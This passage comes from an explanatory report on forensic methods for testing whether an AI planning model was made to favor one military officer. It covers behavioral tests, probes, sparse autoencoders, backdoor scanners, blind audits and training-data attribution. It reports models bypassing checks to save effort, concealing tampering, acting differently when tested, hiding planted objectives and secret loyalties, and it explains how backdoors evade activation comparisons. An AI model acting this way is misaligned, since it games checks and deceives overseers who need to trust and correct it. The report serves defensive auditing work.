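The number of disputes that B wins is also informative. A model that overlooked the rule at random and then decided as before would keep its odds of about 6 to 1, so 90 wins for A should come with about 15 for B. If B wins none, the model breaks the rule only when doing so helps A. An answer such as "refer the dispute, but let A fly until it is settled" would be hard to classify, so investigators should decide how to count it before they see the results. Such choices can matter a lot. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored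 the same set of model answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

Tests should also vary the rule's wording and position. In the shutdown experiments, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, than in the user's message. Aditya and Gerson found that parts of their clarification worked less well than the whole. If a second wording in a different place brought A's wins close to zero, the 90 would reflect a poorly written rule.

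Even that result would not rule out a planted preference. The critic's point about shutdown applies here, because a model that follows an explicit rule over a preference may still have that preference where no rule applies.

### Changing what is at stake for A

A model that favors A's name might only side with A's orders, or it might promote A's interests more generally. To find out which, investigators can vary how much a flight matters to A, from a routine survey to a mission on which A's promotion depends. They can also take A out of the dispute by having two other officers compete for the drones, with A benefiting if a particular one wins. A model that only sides with A's orders should not favor that officer.

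In the most closely related experiment, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues told Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to add an automatic check for certain programming errors to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the save. The model was supposed to correct them, but in 13 percent of runs it took a shortcut and bypassed the check. Its reasoning sometimes included comments on how much work the corrections would be.

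*Model Incrimination* tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking was taking shortcuts to avoid effort. If it was, it should have taken fewer when there was less to correct. The researchers gradually reduced the number of errors, and the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly. They also described the situation to the model as somebody else's and asked what that person should do. The model never recommended leaving the errors in place, which suggests that it had understood the task. The paper concludes that the model has a real disposition towards actions that take less effort.

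The researchers had more difficulty establishing whether the model thought it was acting against the user's wishes. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model with something to hide would choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut, but it didn't. They draw only a tentative conclusion from this, because the model may have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up its work for some other reason. Investigators in the hypothetical case could similarly let the model decide whether B's staff see the explanation of each decision. Withholding the explanation mainly when it had favored A against the rule would be a sign of concealment, but investigators would learn much less if it never withheld one.

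A test that raises the stakes for A needs a control, because a sensible planner gives more drones to more important missions. Investigators should raise the stakes for B by the same amount in a matching set of disputes. If both officers gain equally, the model is responding to the missions' importance, but if A gains more, it is favoring A's interests. The stakes should also include some that a planner ought to ignore, such as A's promotion.

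This effect would be hard to detect in the original disputes, because A already wins 86 percent of them and can hardly win more. In the version with the referral rule, A wins 45 percent, so the rate has room to rise or fall. The investigation of the fundraising email shows how a strong influence can hide a weaker one. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered Kimi K2.5's rate of warning the investors only from 65 to 59 percent. After Aditya and Gerson removed several stronger reasons for a warning, the same change lowered the rate from 19 to 3 percent.

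Changing who stood to lose was more informative. With the same damaging facts in the files, the model disclosed them in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 29 percent of emails to a reporter and 11 percent of emails to landlords. If the model's main goal had been to expose the surveillance, it should have told the reporter more often, so it seems to have been protecting people about to make a financial decision.

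The model's stated reasons would have given a different impression. When it had to justify its edits to the email, it cited the protection of investors every time, legal compliance in 97 percent of cases and ethics in 84 percent. Yet removing the ethical problem lowered the rate of warnings from 65 to 35 percent, by far the largest effect of any single change. In the search for the secret number, another Kimi model called opening the file a legitimate solution about 80 percent of the time when it had done so itself, but never when the researchers described the same act as someone else's.

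Written reasoning can therefore provide leads, as it did when users noticed Grok 4 searching for Musk's views, but investigators need to check the causes it gives. If the hypothetical model writes that A's mission was more urgent, they can make B's mission more urgent and see whether the decision changes. If the decision still favors A, urgency was not the deciding reason.

Even a consistent pattern of behavior can fit more than one motive. Gupta and colleagues point out that the same behavior can come from following unclear instructions, playing a role, applying a habit that training rewarded or pursuing a real internal goal. A model that behaves like A's loyal aide could be playing an aide because its instructions set up that role. Giving it a neutral role would test this, but a role learned in training might persist. The behavior of some models is also hard to explain with a single motive.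 How often DeepSeek V3.2 concealed the tampered test depended on the combination of who had tampered and why, and Aditya and Gerson would not trust their own predictions for untested combinations.

### Removing signs of testing

All of these tests could mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes evaluations for signs of misalignment as still at an early stage. Unlike tests of ability, these evaluations have to establish what a model will do.

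Aditya and Gerson distinguish two kinds of recognition. A model may only notice that a situation seems artificial, or it may also work out what the test is measuring and adjust its behavior to get a good result. The second is more damaging, because a model that doesn't know what investigators are looking for has no clear way to mislead them. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the fundraising email might be part of a test, but it warned the investors almost as often in those runs as in the others. This comparison misses any suspicions the model didn't write down.

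In the hypothetical case, the log is the safest source of test material. Investigators can replay real disputes with their original formatting and mix the edited ones with routine requests, on a copy of the system that controls no aircraft. They can also announce that an audit is under way. If A's wins then fall sharply, the model's behavior depends on whether it appears to be observed, either by design or as a side effect of training against visible favoritism. If nothing changes, the model may still have recognized the replayed disputes as a test before the announcement.

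Exchanging the names can reveal to the model that it is being tested. If the model has learned from news reports that A leads the task force, a roster that puts A in charge of the garrison may look false. A model that hides its preference when it suspects a test would then favor A less in the exchanged disputes, and investigators could wrongly attribute the change to A's post. They can check for this by using two officers who really did exchange commands, so that both rosters were true at different times.

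## Evidence inside the model

Investigators who have the model's weights can also measure its *activations* while it decides. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token in the text and passes to the next layer. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the text, so they change from one dispute to the next. A model that recognizes a test may answer carefully, but it still has to process A's name, so its activations may reveal a preference that doesn't show in its answers.

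In the hypothetical case, the command may only be able to send text to the model, while the contractor and the AI company hold the weights. Either holder could have caused the preference, so investigators should confirm that the files they receive match the deployed model.

### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. Its inputs are activations with labels, such as "about to follow the rule" and "about to break it". Training finds a list of numbers **w** and a constant *b*. For a new activation **h**, the probe then gives

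score = **w** · **h** + *b*

and a high score means that **h** resembles the activations with the first label. The list **w** is a direction in the space of activations, and investigators can later remove that direction to see what changes.

Probes have worked well on models with backdoors, also called *sleeper agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 percent. This means a probe had a more than 99 percent chance of scoring a random bad case higher than a random normal one. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not include the backdoor's trigger.

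A probe shows nothing unusual until some text triggers the behavior. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) calls it unrealistic to expect investigators to have such text. The hypothetical investigators here do have it, because the model's factional preference appears in ordinary disputes. Probes may also fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

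The most obvious probe, one trained to predict which of the 200 disputes A wins, would mislead the hypothetical investigators. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and a probe with that many inputs can almost always fit 200 labels perfectly, even random ones. The investigators would have to test it on new disputes and compare its accuracy with the roughly 86 percent they would get by always answering "A". Even a probe that beat this baseline might only be detecting which mission was more urgent.

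### Sparse autoencoders

A probe only answers a question that investigators have already thought to ask. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts,

**h** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

where each **d** is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and each *f* is its strength. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. People or AI models read the passages where a feature is strong and give it a label such as "military ranks". The output is a list of labelled features for each token.

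The labels are interpretations, and a feature that responds to something may have no effect on what the model does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) demonstrates this with models that continue English text in French or German after a trigger. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. When the researchers removed certain other features, the models stopped switching, and activating some features caused a switch without the trigger. A feature that responds to A's name may only show that the hypothetical model recognizes A. To find out whether the feature affects who gets the drones, investigators have to remove it and rerun the disputes.

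A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model may also have no feature for something the model learned later, so investigators who use it could miss that change.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

If investigators have a copy of the model from before the contractor's training, they can measure what that training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the result:

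**δ** = average of (**h** after fine-tuning − **h** before)

They did this separately for each of the first five tokens, at the middle layer, and then used the model itself to convert **δ** into a ranked list of words. They also added a multiple of **δ** to the activations while the model wrote, which pushed its text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the list included words such as "culinary", and adding **δ** turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into a cake recipe.

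The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. It identified the broad subject for 91 percent of them after at most five questions to the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39 percent with 50 questions. One of the 33 had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and "cat" still appeared near the top of its word list. So the comparison might reveal a preference for A that the hypothetical model inherited from innocuous flight schedules, although one model is little evidence.

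Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time. They tested this by restoring the original activations along **δ**. The models then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text.

They also warn that such test models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow data removed most of the trace, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. They tried at most two ordinary samples for each narrow one. If an insider hid 250 examples among 20,000, as in the earlier calculation, there would be 79 ordinary examples for each planted one. Finding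 no trace of A would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody had planted those 250.

Finding A's name would not prove a preference either. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built several models with backdoors, including one with a negative view of a particular person. For each, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods pointed to the trigger just as strongly in the control, so it had detected text from the training prompts rather than a backdoor. The hypothetical model learned from records full of A's name, so its activations might point to A even if the outcomes in those records had favored neither officer. Investigators should train a control on the same records with the outcomes balanced between A and B.

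Attackers can also evade the comparison. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for departing from the original on text without the trigger, comparisons of activations and outputs mostly failed to find the backdoor. Comparing the weights still worked, but other changes to the model made that method fail, and no method worked against both kinds of evasion. Developers often use a similar penalty to preserve a model's abilities, so a lack of traces on ordinary text doesn't suggest that anyone was hiding something.

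Investigators may not have the original model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes making a substitute by training a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the substitute doesn't learn the hidden behavior, and the two models' activations diverge when a prompt comes close to the trigger.

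One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On one measure, the trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored 3.7. The scores were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7, for a model that showed political bias only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. If a preference depends on several circumstances, the prompts that trigger it could be hard to tell apart from near matches. The method might also miss a preference as common as the hypothetical one, because a substitute trained on prompts about commanders could learn it too.

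### Scanning for a planted trigger

Microsoft announced a scanner in February 2026 that searches for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or its effect. It relies on the tendency of models to memorize the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. As Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, the scanner looks for a trigger as follows:

- It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and the model continues from memory. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
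- It searches the resulting text for fragments that recur.
- It puts each fragment in front of ordinary requests and ranks the fragments by how much they resemble a trigger. A trigger tends to make the output less random and different from normal. The model also processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.

The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

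*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because the clean sample is so small, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 23 percent, based on the Wilson interval. When the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

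Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and can miss other kinds of backdoor. It also fails if the model didn't memorize the poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model of their own.

In the hypothetical case, a clean scan would be weak evidence against tampering, because A wins 172 ordinary disputes without any odd phrase and the model's decisions depend on the circumstances of each. The scan's first stage might still be useful. If the model repeats long passages about A from memory, investigators can search the training files for them. They would need to know where the passages came from before drawing a conclusion, since the model could have memorized honest exercise records as easily as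 planted ones.

### How well auditors do with these tools

In a blind audit, people who don't know what is wrong with a model try to find out. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known example. The model had a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, meaning it sought high scores in ways its developers didn't want, and they had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The teams had different levels of access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions.

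Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 models of AuditBench from Llama 3.3 70B because one model can't show which tools work in general. Each of the 14 hidden behaviors has four versions. They implanted a behavior with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder method that only rewarded evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalized confessions. The models with a secret loyalty subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

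An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. It had another AI write many openings for the model to complete. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, were added by the tools that did look inside the model.

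| How the model learned the behavior | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations demonstrating it | +0.9 | −3.8 |

The internal tools therefore helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with models that learned from documents and received the milder training, but only 22.2 percent with those that learned from conversations and received the stronger training. If somebody trained the hypothetical model on examples of A winning disputes, it would probably be closer to the group that was harder to audit.

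Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model's responses about specific laws were skeptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by conversation, and in eight when it could see features related to regulation and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times.

The behavior most like favoring A was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped to find it, but a technique from the audit by Marks and colleagues did. In this technique, investigators make the model write the user's next message. The model invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the favoritism in 15 of 16 attempts with one model and 14 of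 16 with another. In the hypothetical case, investigators could have the model write the next request for drones and see how often the sender works for A.

The agent often found the right clue but failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of one. The hypothetical investigators already suspect a preference for A, so they should do better than these success rates suggest. But if the preference arose diffusely from broad training, it may be harder to find inside the model than the narrowly trained behaviors in AuditBench.

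### Authority or importance

Exchanging the names already showed that A's name affects the model's decisions. Internal evidence could show whether the model represents A only as an important person, as it would any well-known general, or as someone whose orders take priority.

To distinguish the two, investigators could train one probe on texts about prominent and obscure people that contain no orders. They could train another on disputes that don't involve A or B and where a clear rule says whose instruction counts. These should include cases where the less important person is in charge, such as a young referee and a famous player. The two directions will still overlap, because important people are often in charge. If **a** is the direction for authority and **i** the direction for importance, scaled to length 1, then

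**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **i**)**i**

is the part of authority that importance does not account for. Investigators then put A and 19 similar officers, matched for rank, post and fame, into the same disputes and measure each along **a**′. If A were no different from the others, A would come first about one time in twenty. A first place in several independent sets of disputes would be good evidence that the model represents A as having special authority.

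But the model might represent A this way because it has already decided to give A the drones. To test whether the representation causes the decision, investigators can set A's level along **a**′ to the other officers' average and rerun the 200 disputes. If A's wins fall from 172 to about 110, the number expected for a similar officer with the same post, the preference depends on this direction. Raising a similar officer to A's level should increase that officer's wins.

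This experiment needs two controls. After the change, the model should still follow clear rules in disputes between other people. If it doesn't, the change has only damaged its grasp of authority. Investigators should also change a direction that ought not to matter and check that A still wins about 172 times. Minder and colleagues note that a purely random direction is a poor control because the model may not use it, so they used differences between activations from ordinary text instead.

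The design is untested on a model that is loyal to a person. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* used only black-box methods to study models loyal to one politician and left internal methods to future work.

### Why the weights do not show who wanted the preference

When *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* trained a model only on examples of loyal behavior, the loyalty spread to other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly to those with similar politics. It almost never spread when the data also showed the model refusing to help other politicians. The hypothetical model favors A but has almost no preference for similar officers, so its training data may have included cases in which such officers received no special treatment. An attacker might write these cases to keep the loyalty narrow, but ordinary records about many officers would also contain them.

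Internal evidence can't show whether tampering, ambiguous specification or emergent generalization caused the behavior. The result of training depends on the starting weights, the data, the scores, the settings and some random numbers, not on why someone chose the data. An engineer might pick 100 exercise records because they would make the model favor faction A, while an honest colleague might have picked the same 100 because they came first in the archive. If everything else were equal, the two resulting models would have identical weights, and no measurement could distinguish them.

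AuditBench itself contains an accident of this kind. Some of its models began to invent user replies at the end of their own answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3 percent of the transcripts they checked, almost all from models with the stronger training against confessing. The cause was a bug that had put users' messages where the model's answers should have been in about 11 percent of the training pairs. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent. The models had learned the mistake through the same kind of training that taught them to hide their planted behaviors, and the researchers had to look at the data to learn that it was one.

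A backdoor also doesn't prove intent. Microsoft lists "benign failures" alongside malicious activity as possible causes of backdoor-like behavior, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a user with no bad intentions may include poisoned data by accident. Recovering a working trigger with a scanner shows what the model responds to, but not whether the person who uploaded the data knew the trigger was there.

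The weights can contain signs of concealment. An attacker can hide a backdoor from weight comparisons by shuffling the model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder units, so if the hypothetical model's units were in a different order from the original's, somebody must have run software that rearranged them. It might have been an attacker's tool, but some compression programs also reorder units, so investigators would have to find out who ran it and why.

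## Dating the behavior and tracing it to training data

Swapping the names linked the hypothetical model's preference to A personally, but several kinds of training data could have taught the model to favor that name. If the contractor kept its checkpoints, investigators can find out when the preference appeared and which data the model was training on at the time.

### Searching the checkpoints

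Investigators should run the same test on every checkpoint they examine. In the hypothetical case, the best test is the 200 disputes with the names exchanged, because A then holds the garrison and can't benefit from a preference for the task force. A wins 160 of these disputes with the finished model and 97, close to an even split, with the model the contractor received from the AI company.

The contractor trained that model on 20,000 examples, 25 at a time, and saved a checkpoint after every 625. Counting the starting model as checkpoint 0, there are 33 copies, but investigators don't need to test them all. They can count the preference as present if A wins at least 130 disputes, which is more than four standard deviations from both 97 and 160. They then keep testing the checkpoint halfway through whatever part of the run is still in question:

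- At checkpoint 16, A wins 95, so the preference appeared later.
- At checkpoint 24, A wins 157, so it appeared earlier.
- At checkpoint 20, A wins 92, so it appeared later.
- At checkpoint 22, A wins 151, so it appeared earlier.
- At checkpoint 21, A wins 99, so it appeared between 21 and 22.

Five tests have narrowed the search from 20,000 examples to 625. Investigators can now list the data files, the versions of the training and grading code, and any changed settings in that interval, along with the people and accounts that could alter them. In the hypothetical case, the 625 examples consist of 250 labelled disputes that one engineer uploaded, the 100 exercise records, and 275 flight schedules written by the older model from A's headquarters. Investigators need to know both when each file was uploaded and when the run reached it. The engineer may have uploaded the disputes weeks before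 the run reached them, so whoever was supervising the run when the preference appeared may have had nothing to do with it.

The search works well here because the contractor's software read the files one after another. Developers usually shuffle their data, which would scatter the 250 disputes across the run, with about eight in each interval between checkpoints. A's wins might then climb steadily from 97 to 160, by about two per checkpoint. If the results are independent, the difference between two neighboring checkpoints has a standard error of about ten wins, so a rise of two would be too small to detect. For a rise at that rate to be twice its standard error, investigators would need to test each checkpoint on about 20,000 disputes.

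If the preference rose gradually, the search by halves would still return an interval, but which one would depend on the threshold. A threshold of 130 wins would give the 17th interval, and a threshold of 145 would give the 25th. Investigators should therefore test checkpoints across the whole run and plot the results before they trust a date. The plot would also show a preference that appeared, faded and returned, which the search could miss.

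Even if the model's behavior changed suddenly at checkpoint 22, the training examples just before it may have completed a shift that earlier examples began, as with the late onset of emergent misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's models.

A rough date can still rule out whole stages of training. If the starting model already favored A, the contractor's data could not be the original cause. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) dated an apparently unplanned behavior this way in OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. After the model had learned to imitate good answers, it almost always refused harmful requests. After the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it complied about 7 percent of the time if the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The change therefore came from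 that stage, which used 378,341 pairs. That was too many to read closely, so they needed a way to rank them.

### Influence functions

*Training-data attribution* estimates which training examples caused a behavior. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every example in a large dataset. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. The influence of a training example *z* on a test case *z*′ is

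*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where

- *L* is the penalty that training tries to reduce, such as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer;
- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list of how quickly the penalty changes as each weight changes, measured at the finished model's weights;
- ᵀ means that the first list multiplies what follows to give a single number;
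- *H* is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average penalty over all *n* training examples curves as the weights change, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

Removing the training example *z* should raise the penalty on the test case *z*′ by about *I*/*n*, so a positive influence *I* means that *z* made the answer in the test case more likely.

A model with a single weight is enough to show how this works. Suppose it learns only from the 100 hypothetical exercise records, in which the umpire marked A's order correct 90 times and B's 10 times. The weight is the logarithm of the odds of siding with A, and training settles on a probability of 0.9. The gradient is then −0.1 for a record that A won and 0.9 for one that B won, while *H* is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The test case is a new dispute that goes to A, so its gradient is also −0.1. The influences are

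record that A won: (−0.1) × (−0.1) / 0.09 = 0.11

record that B won: (−0.1) × 0.9 / 0.09 = −1

Dividing by 100 gives a predicted increase of 0.0011 in the penalty from removing one of A's records, and a predicted decrease of 0.01 from removing one of B's. Retraining on the other 99 records gives the same changes to within about 1 percent. Removing one of B's records changes the penalty about nine times as much as removing one of A's because the model assigned A a higher probability of winning.

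The estimate is much less accurate for large groups of records. Suppose investigators balance the records by removing 80 of the 90 that A won. Adding up the influences predicts that the probability of siding with A will fall from 90 to 82 percent, but retraining on ten records of each kind lowers it to 50 percent. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that both the classical method and its own newer version assume that effects add up in this way. The total score of a suspicious batch may therefore greatly understate its effect.

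Large models require further approximations. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that avoid using the full Hessian. GradSim leaves it out and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar replaces it with a simpler table estimated from the gradients. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. All three also compress the gradients to save memory.

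The formula assumes that training has reached a point where any small change to the weights would increase the average penalty, but developers rarely train a large model that far. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets an influence score as the model's response to counting an example slightly more in training, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining without that example would do.

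Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues first applied them to large language models in 2023. Grosse's team examined the top-ranked examples and found that the scores mostly reflected surface features of the text. More recent studies have tested attribution methods on data where researchers know the right answer or can check it by retraining.

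### How accurate the newer methods are

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that teach a particular grammar rule or fact. For test cases that only the model with the full data got right, they checked how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the rule or fact. For their largest model, the best result was 86 percent for one grammar rule but only 30 percent for another, though a keyword search found that rule every time. For facts, no method exceeded 35 percent.

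The errors were often sentences that mentioned only one of the two names in a fact. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one name, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of these sentences may have helped, since a model that has often read "Paris" is more likely to guess it. But investigators who ask what taught the hypothetical model to prefer A could get a list of texts that merely mention A. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame". They trained each model only once, and all the models were far smaller than any a military would use.

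*Representation gradient tracing* has produced much better results on planted data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe each example by two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. One is the activation at the end of the prompt, which summarizes the request. The other is the gradient for the start of the answer, which shows how the activation would need to change to make that answer more likely. The method joins the two lists and ranks training examples by how closely their combined list matches that of the unwanted output. It can also identify the individual words that contributed most.

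In one test, 250 of 5,000 training examples contained a backdoor trigger. In each of three models, at least 99.7 percent of the 250 examples that the new method ranked highest were poisoned. With the older methods, the share was between 4 and 8 percent, about the same as the 5 percent expected from random selection. In a related test on a model with 7 billion weights, the new method took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for classical influence functions.

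The hypothetical case would be harder because the poisoned examples would make up only 1.25 percent of the data (250 of 20,000), compared with 5 percent in that test. The poisoned examples in that test also shared a trigger with the test prompts, and a method that compares activations may pick out examples that resemble the prompts whether or not they caused the behavior. In the hypothetical case, all the disputes about A resemble one another, so the method may pick out honest examples as well as poisoned ones.

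Emergent misalignment is a better comparison in one respect, because the behavior looks nothing like the data that caused it. *Follow the Gradient* compared 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code with the harmful answers that models gave after training on the insecure code. In one model, a random insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time. In another, it did so only 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Scores that weak might help identify a suspicious dataset, but they are of little use for judging any single example. The method is fast enough for a first search, since it processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips.

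*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) tested its influence scores by retraining a model with some examples removed. When trained on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 45 percent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The scores were therefore informative, but no small group of examples was responsible for the misalignment. Training on 5 percent of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. If the hypothetical investigators removed only the 50 most influential of the 250 disputes, the other 200 might still be enough to teach the preference.

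Attribution can also start from a trait instead of a particular answer. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) look for the training examples that strengthen a chosen direction in the model's activations. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions pointed to data about legal terms and tax relief. The new method pointed to data about crime and conspiracy theories, and removing the examples it ranked highest reduced the bad behavior more. A simplified version was about 20 times faster but sometimes failed when the training data and the behavior concerned different subjects. In the hypothetical case, investigators could look for the examples that moved A higher on the authority direction described earlier.

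Xiao and Aranguri also used activations, in their case to rank the preference pairs behind OLMo 2's lapses. In some of the pairs they found, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63 percent, and reversing the preference in those pairs instead reduced them by 78 percent. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge that assessed each pair.

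This was possible because AllenAI publishes its data and checkpoints. Investigators who suspect pretraining often have neither. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) had to search a public collection of text in place of the models' real pretraining data. It then trained models on the documents it found to test whether those documents would cause misalignment. A positive result shows that text of that kind can cause the behavior, but not that the original model was trained on it.

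### An audit with the data and both models

An AI agent can do some of this work if it has the training data and the versions of the model from before and after training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an agent could catch customers who misuse a developer's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the dataset, question both versions of the model, write code and run a set of harmful requests. It then gave each training job a risk score from 0 to 10.

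The researchers built eight models with known attacks and five with harmless data, and had the agent audit each one 20 times. The attacks included backdoors, harmful requests in cipher, and a dataset in which only 1 percent of the examples were malicious. The agent detected 56.2 percent of the attacks when the cut-off was set to allow false alarms in 1 percent of audits of harmless models. The table shows how much the detection rate depended on what the agent could use.

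| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1 percent false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| All the tools | 56.2% |

The agent got ideas about what to test from the data. After reading examples in cipher, it could write to the model in the same cipher and decode the harmful reply. It did worst on a model trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher, where the data contained no visible clue. In the hypothetical case, the flight schedules from the older model could pose the same problem.

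The 1 percent false-alarm rate is uncertain because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. The Wilson interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.4 percent, and the real uncertainty is greater because those audits covered only five models. When the cut-off allowed no false alarms, detection with all the tools fell to 6.2 percent. With access only to the data and both models, a single audit detected 5.6 percent of attacks without a false alarm, but having another agent review ten separate audits raised this to 49.4 percent.

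Some jobs that were not attacks deserved their high scores because ordinary training had weakened the model's safeguards. The agent was scoring danger, and an accident can be as dangerous as an attack. Egler and colleagues knew which jobs were attacks because they had created them. An agent auditing the hypothetical model would need to use the disputes between A and B instead of a list of harmful requests, and a high score would still not establish what the engineer intended.

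### Retraining with one thing changed

Investigators can use attribution scores and audits to identify suspect data. To test whether that data caused the behavior, they can change it, retrain the model and repeat the 200 disputes with the names swapped. The table shows what should happen to the preference for A under each explanation.

| Change before retraining | Implantation | Ambiguous specification | Emergent generalization |
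|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspect batch of 250 disputes | Disappears if the batch was the only tampering | Weakens if the batch contained many skewed labels | Little change, unless the batch contained the misleading pattern |
| Balance the exercise records between A and B | Little change | Little change | Weakens sharply if the records taught it |
| Rewrite the vague rule and relabel the disputes | Persists, unless the new labels also correct the planted ones | Disappears in disputes the new rule covers | Mostly persists |
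| Scramble the officers' names in every example | Disappears, unless disguised data carries it without the name | Disappears for A's name, but may remain for the post | Disappears if these examples taught it, but persists if pretraining did |
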